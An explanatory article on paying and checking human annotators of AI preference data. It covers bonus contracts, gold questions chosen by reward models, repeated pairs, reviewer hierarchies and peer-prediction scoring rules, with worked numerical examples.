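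The buyer can't see θ, so it estimates θ from the gold questions by taking the value that makes the observed answers most likely. In the example, an annotator who gets a share *s* of the gold questions right has an estimated θ of (*s* − 0.5) / 0.45, so 16 out of 20 corresponds to careful reading about two-thirds of the time. The buyer then offers a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark. Economists call this two-level pay scheme a binary contract.

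Suppose the bonus is $100, and reading the whole batch carefully costs the annotator $50 more in time than guessing. Full care almost guarantees the bonus and leaves an average gain of $49.70. But the annotator gains the most, about $51.60 on average, by reading only 92% of the items carefully, which saves $4 worth of time and still passes 97.5% of the time.

If the buyer uses 200 gold questions instead of 20 and sets the pass mark at 160, luck matters less. An annotator who still read 92% of the items carefully would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and can safely read fewer of them carefully. The annotator's best choice falls to about 80%, so the extra gold questions have made the work worse. To get the annotator back to 92%, the buyer has to raise the pass mark to about 173. The annotator then fails about 0.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% when there were 20 questions.

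Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the buyer adjusts the contract to keep effort at the desired level, the variance of the test result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Here, that variance is almost the same as the chance of failing through bad luck. No pass-or-fail bonus based on this kind of estimate can guarantee a faster rate. If effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially.

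A little more effort benefits an annotator only if it turns a fail into a pass. With n gold questions, this is likely only when the annotator's true level is within about 1/√n of the pass mark, and the likelihood falls on either side like a bell curve. The annotator adds effort until the burden of adding more outweighs the expected gain, which happens at a level about √(log n / n) above the mark. As n grows, this level moves closer to the mark, which offsets most of the extra accuracy of a longer test.

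In the model, annotators dislike risk, so the buyer has to pay them more if they might lose the bonus through bad luck. If annotators were indifferent to risk, only the average payment would matter to them, and in theory one gold question would be enough.

A buyer can avoid the sharp threshold by paying a little for each correct gold answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that under this linear contract, the buyer's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no other contract makes it shrink at a faster rate. But Liu, Cai and colleagues say a linear contract gives the buyer less definite control over how much effort the annotator chooses.

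The slow rate for the bonus also depends on annotators being able to fine-tune their effort. In earlier work, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) found that the loss shrinks exponentially when people can choose only between a few fixed levels, such as reading properly or not reading at all. The annotator in the model also knows the pass mark. Aiming just above it is harder when vendors keep their criteria secret, although annotators can learn roughly where it is if they see who gets removed.

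### Choosing the questions

The model also assumes that annotators treat gold questions like any others and that careful people give the same answer to them. Careful people often disagree about preference pairs, which makes many pairs unusable as gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of two competent answers about the history of the bed.

The buyer uses a reward model to find usable pairs. The model estimates the probability *p* that people prefer the first answer, and the certainty of the pair is 2 × |*p* − 0.5|. This is 0 for an even split and close to 1 when *p* is near 0 or 1. The buyer takes the most certain pairs, ideally a few dozen to a hundred, and can ask experts to remove bad ones. Because the pairs come from the buyer's own dataset, they look like the rest of it.

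Liu, Cai and colleagues tested one reward model on six preference datasets. On most of them, it matched the recorded choice in over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, and two other reward models showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that annotators tend to agree on pairs a reward model is certain about, but not all of those annotators are people, because one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, consists of ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.

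They then recruited 90 annotators on Prolific to choose the safer of two chatbot answers. Each annotator judged nine pairs, two of them gold, and those who got both gold pairs right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions were pairs on which a reward model's confidence had exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, each with an added sentence identifying it as an attention check and giving the answer to select. The researchers measured quality by accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs, which they had picked for their fairly clear answers.

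| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

As the researchers had expected, the gap between good and worse annotators was wider on the questions chosen by the reward model, but only by 4.1 points, less than a third of one question per person. Even if half of each group had failed, which would make the comparison about as precise as possible, the margin of error would be around ten points, so the result could easily be chance.

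The instructed checks also had a flaw that may have narrowed their gap. The added sentence named one of the two answers at random. In one published question, the named answer explained how to humiliate an ex-partner online, so an annotator who conscientiously picked the safer answer would have failed.

The experiment was about telling annotators apart. It doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it and there was no group without it for comparison. The instructions also told everyone that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions. Real preference work contains many pairs that are closer in quality than these, and an annotator who does well on the clear ones may still guess when the choice takes some thought.

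### Questions that a chatbot can answer

If a reward model is almost certain about a pair, a good chatbot will probably choose the same answer. The selection method therefore favors questions that are easy for chatbots, which a buyer may not want annotators to use. An annotator who pastes every pair into a chatbot would collect the bonus, and the buyer would receive the chatbot's opinion on the close pairs, where a person's opinion mattered most.

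Instructed checks are no better at stopping this. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) offered crowd workers a bonus for passing a check designed to be simple and easy to spot. Only 24% of the workers passed, while the AI models Gemma3 and o3-mini both did. A buyer who kept only the people who passed a check like this might end up with a disproportionate share of chatbot users.

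In principle, a buyer could look for gold questions that careful people answer correctly and chatbots get wrong. These are harder to find than questions a reward model is sure about, and the buyer would have to retest them whenever a better chatbot came out. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* dealt with AI use separately, by telling participants not to use AI, blocking known AI browser agents, and flagging anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. Those measures address how the annotator works, which a buyer can't learn from a gold question.

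### When annotators compare notes

Gold questions work only as long as annotators can't recognize them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) found in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that annotators who share what they have seen can work out which items are probably gold. Trusted answers are expensive, so the pool of gold questions is usually small, and each one comes up more often than an ordinary question.

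The follow-up paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), considers a job with 2,000 ordinary questions, each shown to three people, and a pool of 100 gold questions. The default settings of the platform studied let an annotator answer up to 81 ordinary questions and 19 gold ones. If everyone did the maximum, each gold question would appear about 14 times on average, compared with three times for an ordinary one.

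Checco and colleagues estimated the damage by replaying the records of two real labelling jobs and simulating annotators who shared everything and answered carefully only when they suspected a gold question. In the larger job, with 230 workers and about 76,000 answers, this halved the time per page. Scores fell by about 4% but stayed above the 70% that workers needed to continue. In some versions of the smaller job, workers needed only a fifth of the original time. These results assume that every worker takes part. If only a tenth did, they would save almost no time.

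Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 people, some saw every gold question marked as such. They spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87%, compared with 79% for workers who saw no marks, and their time per page was not significantly different. When the marks were unreliable, people worked much as they would have without them. The researchers suggest that the work was less stressful when people knew which questions were tests. However, the marks came openly from whoever set the task, and people who join a group to save time may use marks differently.

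The obvious remedy is a larger pool of gold questions. In the example job, the pool would have to grow from 100 questions to about 470 before each one appeared no more often than an ordinary question. This is expensive if experts write the answers. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. Choosing gold questions with a reward model should be much cheaper, since the experts would only have to confirm answers, but the buyer still pays annotators to answer questions that produce no new data.

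The buyer can also keep refreshing the pool with new gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) discusses doing this by generating questions with software or by having experts validate selected answers as the work comes in. The new questions have to be more than slight variations on old ones, because annotators who compare notes can still recognize those. Checco and colleagues also tried spreading the existing questions more evenly, by always showing the gold question that had appeared least often so far, but it made no significant difference.

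Keeping the same annotators for longer saves gold questions, because each newcomer's entry test uses some up. It may also produce better labels, since people improve with practice. A buyer can look for annotators who are much slower on gold questions than on other questions, but some honest people also slow down when they think they recognize a test.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeated pairs can also serve as a score, with no need for trusted answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring and recommend it for preference work. It needs no expert, and an unusual taste does not count against anyone. In their model, the chance that an annotator repeats a choice is

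P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of pairs the annotator reads properly (the θ of the earlier model) and δ measures how unsteady the annotator's choices are even with full care. A coin-flipper has an η of 0 and repeats half the choices. A careful annotator with a δ of 0.02 repeats 99% of them, and one who reads only 80% of the pairs repeats about 89%.

Annotators can also be checked against an expert who labels the same pairs. On a pair where people split 60 to 40 and the expert is equally uncertain, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who reads only 80% of the pairs and guesses on the rest agrees 51.6% of the time. The expert would have to label an enormous number of such pairs to tell the two annotators apart. On a pair that splits 90 to 10, the figures are 82% and 75.6%, so far fewer pairs are needed.

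The advantage of repeats depends on δ being small. In the study of chatbots that remember their users, described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, which would put δ at 0.64. An annotator who read only 80% of the pairs would then repeat 64.4% of choices, and the buyer would need nearly 40 times as many repeats as with a δ of 0.02 to tell such annotators from careful ones equally reliably. An expert would then be the better check on clear pairs, but still not on close ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed the values of δ in their comparison, so the case for repeats is weaker than it looks until someone measures δ among paid annotators.

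Paying for consistency also rewards careless annotators. The model assumes that they choose at random, but they could instead always choose the first answer without reading either one. If the buyer shows the two answers in the same order both times, an annotator who does this repeats every choice. With 20 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 16, they earn the bonus every time, while a careful annotator who repeats 68% of choices earns it only 18% of the time. Swapping the order would catch annotators who always choose the first answer, but not those who always choose the longer one or remember their earlier choices.

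Repeats are therefore better for spotting random clicking than for setting pay. They work best alongside gold questions, which catch fixed habits as long as the right answer is sometimes the shorter one and sometimes the second one.

### Reviewers who need reviewing

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert reviewer would have to check to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80 or 90% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, the reviewer would need to check 100 to 500 labels to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. These figures are optimistic because they assume the reviewer knows exactly how the population would split on each pair. The fourth dataset had clearer pairs and required far fewer labels.

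Checking an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean having reviewers read a few hundred of them every week. A company that could afford this might as well pay the reviewers to do the labelling. It would also have to find out whether the reviewers were careful, since they have the same reasons to save effort as the annotators.

Careless reviewing is hard to notice when most of the work is good. If nine in ten labels are acceptable, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time. The buyer can catch such reviewers by planting faulty labels among the real ones. These planted labels work as gold questions for reviewers, and someone who approves everything will miss all of them.

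*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes checking workers through a hierarchy. A supervisor checks some of the work of the people in the top layer, and each layer checks the one below it. If everyone can check ten others, three layers cover 1,110 people while the supervisor checks only ten, so the supervisor's workload stays bounded however large the crowd becomes. But the scheme is designed for tasks with objective answers. When a reviewer and an annotator disagree about a close preference, they may just have different tastes. An annotator who wants a good score then has a reason to learn what the reviewer likes and answer accordingly, and the buyer would get the reviewer's opinion repeated by several annotators.

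Software can replace some reviewers. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes automated reviewing agents that must match expert human reviewers before the company uses them. Fatigue doesn't affect these agents, but matching the experts is a good standard only if the experts are good, so somebody still has to check the experts. Buyers who cannot afford enough trusted checks can combine a few of them with scores based on comparing annotators' answers.

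## Scoring annotators by comparison with their peers

A buyer without trusted answers can give the same item to two annotators and pay both when they agree. This rule, called output agreement, is the simplest kind of peer score, and annotators can game it without reading the items. Suppose two careful annotators check chatbot answers for factual errors. They both say yes on 40% of items, both say no on 30% and disagree on the other 30%. At $1 per match, they average 70 cents an item. If they both always say yes, they earn $1 an item.

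Output agreement can also punish an honest annotator for seeing something unusual. Suppose annotators look for threats in social media posts. One post in 13 contains a threat, which 70% of careful annotators notice. In any other post, 5% of them think they see one. Each annotator then sees a threat in 10% of posts, but a second annotator will agree about only 40% of those. Someone who sees a threat therefore scores better on average by answering "no threat", which has a 60% chance of matching. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) state that output agreement works only if, whatever an annotator sees, the other annotator is most likely to report seeing the same thing.

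Theorists developed peer prediction to try to solve both problems. They use the word "signal" for what an annotator believes or observes about an item before reporting anything.

### Paying for how well a report predicts another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes that the buyer turn each annotator's report into a forecast of what another annotator will report, and pay for the forecast's accuracy. In the threat example, the forecast probability that a second annotator will report a threat is 40% if the first reports one and about 7% if the first does not. The buyer grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average score is highest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. A common choice is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

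Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, adjust the method slightly. They subtract the score of the forecast that the buyer would have made without the report, which here is 10%. An annotator then earns points only for improving on what the buyer already knew:

| | Second annotator reports a threat | Second annotator reports none |
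|---|---|---|
| **First annotator reports a threat** | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| **First annotator reports none** | −0.41 | 0.04 |

Agreeing on the rare answer earns far more than agreeing on the common one. An annotator who sees a threat is probably in the minority, but still expects 0.31 points for reporting it and −0.14 for reporting no threat. An annotator who sees no threat expects 0.01 points for saying so and −0.29 for reporting one. Each annotator therefore does best by reporting honestly if the others do too, which economists call a truthful equilibrium.

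Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If all annotators report a threat in every post, each earns 1.39 points per post, about 37 times the honest average of 0.037, and no one gains by being the only one to report differently. A better formula won't solve this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings about two annotators who answer a single yes-or-no question and report nothing else. In that setting, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that pays more and gives the buyer no information.

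The 2005 method also relies on a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how often each answer occurs and how one person's answer relates to another's. The buyer must also know these probabilities before collecting any labels, which may be realistic for a task the buyer has run for years but is hardly realistic for a new one.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

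Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the buyer to know the prior by asking people for two things: their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. In Kong and Schoenebeck's presentation, the answer earns an information score:

information score = log(actual share giving that answer / share predicted by a randomly chosen other person)

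If 30% of people choose an answer and the other person predicted that 20% would, everyone who chose it earns log 1.5, or about 0.41. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

The method works because a reasonable person treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a very large crowd judges one post from the threat example. Those who see a threat predict that 40% of people will report one, and the rest predict 7%. If the post contains a threat, 70% report it, which is more than anyone predicted, so "threat" earns 1.10 points on average and "no threat" earns −0.83. If the post is harmless, only 5% report a threat, which is fewer than anyone predicted, so "threat" earns −0.38 and "no threat" earns 0.04.

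Someone who sees a threat puts the chance that it is real at 7 in 13. That person scores about 0.42 points on average by reporting the threat honestly and −0.43 by hiding it. If everyone agrees to report a threat, they gain nothing, because they also predict that everyone will report one, and an answer exactly as common as predicted scores zero. Prelec proved that the equilibrium in which everyone is honest has the highest total score, as long as the information score counts for more than the prediction score.

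The proof assumes an infinite number of respondents, but a buyer of labels usually pays for two to five opinions per item. Later versions are designed for small groups, though they can again reward people for all giving the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that one of them pays its maximum when this happens. The predictions are also extra work for annotators, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people are good enough at reasoning about probabilities.

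### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh ask annotators only for their answers, but require each of them to label several items. The buyer pays a bonus when two annotators agree on the same item. It then takes one other item from each annotator, making sure that these are different items, and deducts a penalty if the two answers happen to match:

score = (1 if they agree on the shared item) − (1 if they agree on two different items)

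Agreement on different items reveals nothing about either item. It only shows how often the two would match by habit or luck.

In the factual-error example, two honest annotators agree on a shared item 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 of the time. Each says yes on 55% of items, so on two different items they both say yes with probability 0.55² = 0.3025 and both say no with probability 0.45² = 0.2025, for a total match rate of 0.505. Their average score is the difference, 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. If both always say yes, their answers always match, whether the items are the same or different, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

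Someone who always says yes while the other annotator is honest also averages zero, because 55% of the answers match in both comparisons. Anyone who flips a coin averages zero too. An annotator who reads half the items and guesses on the rest averages half of what an honest annotator does.

The buyer can reduce the role of luck by averaging over several penalty items. Shnayder and colleagues give an example in which one annotator labels items A and B and another labels B, C and D. Both say yes on B, which earns the bonus. The first said no on A, and the second said no on C and yes on D. The answer on A matches one of those two answers, so the penalty is half a point and each annotator earns half a point.

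The buyer must also set the value of a point. For the annotator in the first section, careful reading took $2.25 more of their time per item than guessing. Honest work earns an average of 0.195 points an item, so a point must be worth at least $11.54 to make up for that. A single item can score −1, and Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding one point to every score prevents negative payments. This would raise the average payment for honest work from $2.25 to $13.79 an item, more than three times the $4 the annotator was earning.

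Settling up after many items costs less, because bad luck tends to even out. Over 100 shared items with fresh penalty items each time, a careful annotator averages 19.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 7, and would rarely end below zero. An annotator who reads only half the items averages just under 10 points with about the same spread, so the two will often be hard to tell apart.

Honest work is also less profitable when one answer is rare. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, if careful annotators are right with probability *p* and a share *h* of the items are truly "yes", the average honest score is 2(2*p* − 1)²*h*(1 − *h*). With *p* at 90%, this is 0.32 when half the items are "yes" but only 0.06 when one in 20 is. A buyer looking for rare threats would have to pay about five times as much per point to make careful reading worthwhile.

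Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no annotator earns more in any other equilibrium. This holds even if annotators differ in ability and use different strategies on different items.

### Questions with more than two answers

The original rule covers only yes-or-no questions. The obvious extension is to count identical answers as agreement and all others as disagreement. This works when the options are clearly distinct, such as whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks, but fails when some answers are close to each other, as grades are. Suppose two careful annotators grade chatbot answers as poor, fair or good. The table shows how often each pair of grades occurs and, in brackets, the rate expected if the annotators were grading two different items.

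| | Second says poor | Second says fair | Second says good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First says poor** | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.12) |
| **First says fair** | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.12) |
| **First says good** | 0.03 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.12) | 0.32 (0.16) |

When annotators grade honestly, their grades match 60% of the time on shared items and 34% of the time on different items, and their score is the difference, 0.26. If they grade every "fair" answer as "poor", the match rates rise to 84% and 52%, and the score rises to 0.32. Their score is 23% higher even though they have dropped a distinction the buyer wanted.

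Shnayder and colleagues solve this with the correlated agreement mechanism. Two grades count as agreeing if annotators give that pair to the same item more often than to two different items. In the table, poor and fair count as agreeing, while good agrees only with itself. Honest annotators score 0.32, and they no longer gain by calling fair answers poor. Someone who gives everything the same grade still averages zero. The buyer has to know which pairs of grades count as agreeing, but not the exact probabilities.

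Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions, to see how common the problem is. The simpler rule requires that seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely from a second person. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none of those with more. Shared grading scales are common in annotation too, so a buyer who uses the simpler rule on them will often pay people to merge grades.

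### The scores as measures of shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that these rules have a common structure. Honest annotators earn, on average, a form of mutual information, which measures how much one person's answer reveals about another's. One version adds up the gaps between how often each pair of answers occurs on the same item and how often it would occur by chance:

MI = Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

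In the factual-error example, each of the four pairs of answers has a gap of 0.0975, so the total is 0.39. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score of 0.195 is half of that. The adjusted 2005 method with logarithmic scoring gives a score equal to Shannon's better-known version of mutual information, which is the 0.037 in the threat example.

Measures of this kind obey the data-processing inequality. Annotators cannot increase the mutual information between their report and someone else's by altering the signal they observed, unless they have another source of information about the other report. Lying, rounding and adding noise are all ways of altering the signal. For instance, an annotator who reverses a random fifth of their honest answers lowers the average score from 0.195 to 0.117.

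With an unlimited number of items, the buyer could calculate mutual information from the reports and pay annotators that amount. Honesty would then be an annotator's best choice whatever the others did, a property called dominant truthfulness. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule lacks this property. If the other annotator reverses every answer, an honest annotator averages −0.195 under their rule and would do better to reverse everything too. The honest annotator would lose nothing under mutual information, because reversing every answer does not change it.

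Annotators who honestly share a misconception will agree on the same items and can earn excellent scores, so high mutual information does not mean that their answers are right.

### Three kinds of truthfulness

Theorems about peer prediction use "truthful" in several senses, and the differences affect what a buyer can expect.

| Property | What it guarantees about pay when everyone is honest |
|---|---|
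| Truthful | Nobody can earn more by being the only one to change strategy. |
| Informed-truthful | No combination of strategies pays more, and any in which someone answers without looking pays less. |
| Strongly truthful | Every other combination pays less, except that everyone relabelling the answers in the same way may pay the same. |

The first property is weak by itself. Paying everybody a flat dollar is truthful, because nobody can gain by lying. Even a strictly truthful rule, under which a lone liar earns less, can have a lazy equilibrium that pays more than telling the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is strongly truthful for yes-or-no questions. Correlated agreement is always informed-truthful, and it is strongly truthful under further conditions, mainly that no two answers have the same pattern of agreement with the others. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states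 a related result, that this condition ensures a lone liar earns less with as few as two participants and two tasks. In the online courses, about half of the questions met the condition.

The grading example does not meet it, because poor and fair agree with the same grades. Annotators who merge them score 0.32, the same as honest ones. Shnayder and colleagues think this is acceptable, since people who have already done the reading have no reason to misreport. But an annotator could earn the same pay for less work by skimming each answer just long enough to see whether it is good and calling everything else poor. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people make either a full effort or none.

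Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some patterns of answers, no bonus-penalty rule, however elaborate, is strongly truthful, even if the buyer knows all the probabilities. Some of Kong and Schoenebeck's measures can separate such answers, but their proof needs infinitely many items.

The exception for relabelling is there because a buyer who sees only the reports cannot tell two situations apart. In the first, honest annotators say yes on 55% of items. In the second, honest annotators would say yes on 45%, but they have all agreed to swap yes and no. Swapping in the second situation produces the same reports as honesty in the first, and vice versa, so any rule based only on the reports that pays more for honesty in the first situation must pay more for swapping in the second.

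This is a small worry in practice. Swapping takes as much work as answering honestly, scores no higher, and requires everyone to join in, since a lone swapper averages −0.195. A few gold questions would also expose it.

### Similar items and independent signals

The penalty cancels out lazy agreement only if annotators can't tell items apart without doing the work. Suppose half of the chatbot answers come from a model known for its errors and half from a reliable one, and annotators can see which is which. They could say yes to everything from the first model and no to everything from the second. They would then agree on every shared item, while their answers to different items would match only half the time. This would give them a score of 0.5, more than twice what careful readers earn.

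If the buyer takes penalty items only from the same model's answers, the score for this trick drops to zero. This works for features the buyer has thought of, but it leaves fewer items for each comparison. There are also rules for mixed sets of tasks, such as those in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016). Preference labels need a rule of their own because comparisons between different pairs are not interchangeable, as *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) points out.

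The theorems also assume that annotators' answers are related only through the signal the buyer wants. Shnayder and colleagues mention students who might grade an essay by its length. Honest grading is safe from such a shortcut only if it produces a higher score than the shortcut could. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators can use a chatbot's answers as a similar shortcut. The data-processing inequality does not protect against these shortcuts, because the annotator is replacing the intended signal with a different one rather than distorting it.

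### Enough shared items

Correlated agreement works with very few items if the buyer already knows which answers tend to occur together. Otherwise the buyer has to learn this from the reports, which lets annotators influence the rule that scores them. Shnayder and colleagues therefore split the items into two halves and use the reports on each half to set the rule for the other. Even if annotators could choose the rule freely, they could not score higher than they would by reporting honestly under the correct rule.

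This version is only approximately informed-truthful. To ensure with high probability that nobody can gain more than a small amount ε over honest reporting, the number of items must grow in proportion to *n*³/ε², where *n* is the number of possible answers. Moving from a yes-or-no question to a five-point scale multiplies the number of items needed by about 16, and halving ε multiplies it by four. Two people have to label each item.

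Kong and Schoenebeck's earlier proof needed infinitely many tasks to make honesty an annotator's best choice whatever the others do. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) shows that a fixed number can be enough. But this guarantee is about average pay, and individual scores can still be imprecise, so a buyer with few items will sometimes pay a careless annotator more than a careful one.

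### Annotators who see things differently

Rules that use many items let annotators have less in common than the 2005 method does. Under correlated agreement, annotators do not need to know any probabilities, and they can differ in skill as long as the same pairs of answers are positively correlated for any two annotators.

Differences in taste can break this condition. Suppose most annotators like detailed answers, but one prefers short ones and agrees with a typical colleague on only 40% of shared items. If they all say yes about as often as in the factual-error example, that annotator's score is 0.40 − 0.505 = −0.105. The annotator could get +0.105 by reversing every honest answer. One remedy, from Agarwal and colleagues, is to group similar annotators and score them accordingly. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes this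 approach as a way to learn the patterns from fewer answers. In preference work, the buyer must therefore find the groups with different tastes before it can pay their members fairly.

A more recent reply relies on large numbers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate language models. A separate model, called an expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns the improvement in the prediction. If everyone shares a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and none pays more. Qiu and colleagues then drop the shared prior and assume only that participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population. Honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

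(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here, I limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, L limits how far two priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, nobody gains more than ε by being the only one to lie.

The pool sizes given by the formula can be very large. In the threat example, I is about 1.39. Suppose people's estimates of how common each answer is differ by at most a factor of two, which makes L about 0.69. For a buyer who wants 95% certainty that nobody can gain more than 0.01 points, roughly a quarter of the honest average, about 18,000 participants and 18,000 experts would be enough. Smaller pools may well work in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number and not a minimum. But the theorem shows only that honesty is close to an equilibrium. Without a shared prior, it does not show that honesty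 scores higher than a lazy convention.

### Turning scores into pay

All of these guarantees are about average scores, so they apply to pay only if each extra point earns the same amount of money. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out that many buyers instead pay a bonus to annotators whose scores reach a threshold, and that honesty may then no longer be an equilibrium.

The peer truth serum pays for agreement in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the threat example, agreeing on a threat earns 1/0.1 = 10 points and agreeing on no threat earns 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Over ten posts, an honest annotator with honest colleagues averages 13.3 points, while someone who always reports a threat averages 10. If the buyer pays a bonus only for 20 points or more, the honest annotator gets it 14% of the time and the one who always reports a threat gets it 26% of the time, because always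 giving the rare answer produces very high scores more often. Removing annotators with low scores, the usual penalty in this industry, also creates a threshold.

A buyer can fix this by holding a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning. Annotators then want the highest average score, however they feel about risk. But a lottery adds a lot of luck. If the chance of winning rises evenly from 0 at a score of −1 to 100% at a score of 1, a careful annotator in the factual-error example wins 60% of the time on a single item and a guesser wins 50%. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues reduce the role of luck by dividing the items into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results.

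For yes-or-no questions, they also propose a rule called enforced agreement. The buyer fixes in advance how many times each annotator may say yes, randomly changes any surplus answers, and pays for plain agreement. Saying yes to everything no longer helps, because the buyer changes many of those answers to no. In most of their tests with two possible answers, scores under this rule tracked effort more clearly than scores under the other rules that are safe to use with thresholds.

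### When other annotators do not read

Under the bonus-penalty rules, annotators earn nothing if they all guess, but this is still an equilibrium. An annotator who expects everyone else to guess cannot earn anything by reading, because there are no careful reports to agree with. The theorems show that honest work is the most profitable equilibrium, but do not establish whether a group of annotators will reach it.

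The more annotators are paid per point, the fewer careful colleagues they need for reading to be worthwhile. At $11.54 a point, reading just covers its cost when everyone else reads too. If only 80% of the others do, careful work earns an average of $1.80 an item but costs $2.25 in time, so the annotator does better to guess. Others may then start guessing too. If the buyer doubles the rate, reading is worthwhile as long as at least half of the others read.

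Trusted annotators can keep the others from answering without reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted person labels each item honestly and more accurately than a coin flip, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The buyer doesn't need to know who the trusted people are. But the smaller the chance, the more the buyer must pay per point. If one colleague in ten is trustworthy and as accurate as the annotators in the example, and the rest always say yes, reading is worth an annotator's effort only at about $115 a point. Once everyone reads, the buyer owes an average of $22.50 an item at that rate.

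## Peer scoring for preferences, rankings and written answers

Bonus-penalty scoring, which deducts points for matching answers to different items, assumes that the items are interchangeable. If every prompt has two answers, shown in random order, comparisons on different prompts are roughly interchangeable, and the buyer can still use this scoring. The assumption fails when annotators compare several answers to the same prompt in pairs. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C, so the labels are related even though the pairs are different.

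### Using a third answer as a check

Chen, Feng and Yu turn this relation into a score. Suppose an annotator compares answer *a* with answer *a′*. The buyer picks a third answer, *a″*, and looks up two other annotators: one who compared *a″* with *a′*, and one who compared *a″* with *a*. Each report *s* is +1 if the person preferred the answer named first and −1 otherwise. The annotator earns

score = s(a, a′) × s(a″, a′) − s(a, a′) × s(a″, a)

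The annotator gains by agreeing with the person who compared *a″* with *a′* and loses by agreeing with the person who compared *a″* with *a*. Preferring *a* to *a′* is a sign that *a* is strong and *a′* is weak, so the third answer, *a″*, should beat *a′* more often than it beats *a*.

The annotator scores 2 if the peers place the third answer between the other two, in the order the annotator reported. The score is 0 if the peers place it above both or below both. The score is −2 if the three reports form a circle, in which *a* beats *a′*, *a′* beats *a″*, and *a″* beats *a*.

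For example, a chatbot gives three answers to a medical question. A is accurate and clear, B is accurate but vague, and C contains an error. People prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula with equally spaced rewards. When an annotator compares A with C, the buyer uses B as the third answer. The peer who compares B with C reports 0.5 on average, and the peer who compares B with A reports −0.5 on average. Reporting that A is better therefore earns 1 point on average, and reporting that C is better loses 1 point on average. Careful annotators prefer A 90% of the time, so they average 0.8 points.

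| The annotator compares | The two peers compare | Average honest score |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | B with C, and B with A | 0.80 |
| A with B | C with B, and C with A | 0.15 |
| B with C | A with C, and A with B | 0.15 |

If the buyer picks the pair at random, careful work averages about 0.37 points and a coin flip averages zero. If everyone always chooses the answer named first, they all score zero too. The buyer would have to pay about $6.14 per point to cover the $2.25 of extra time that careful reading took in the earlier example.

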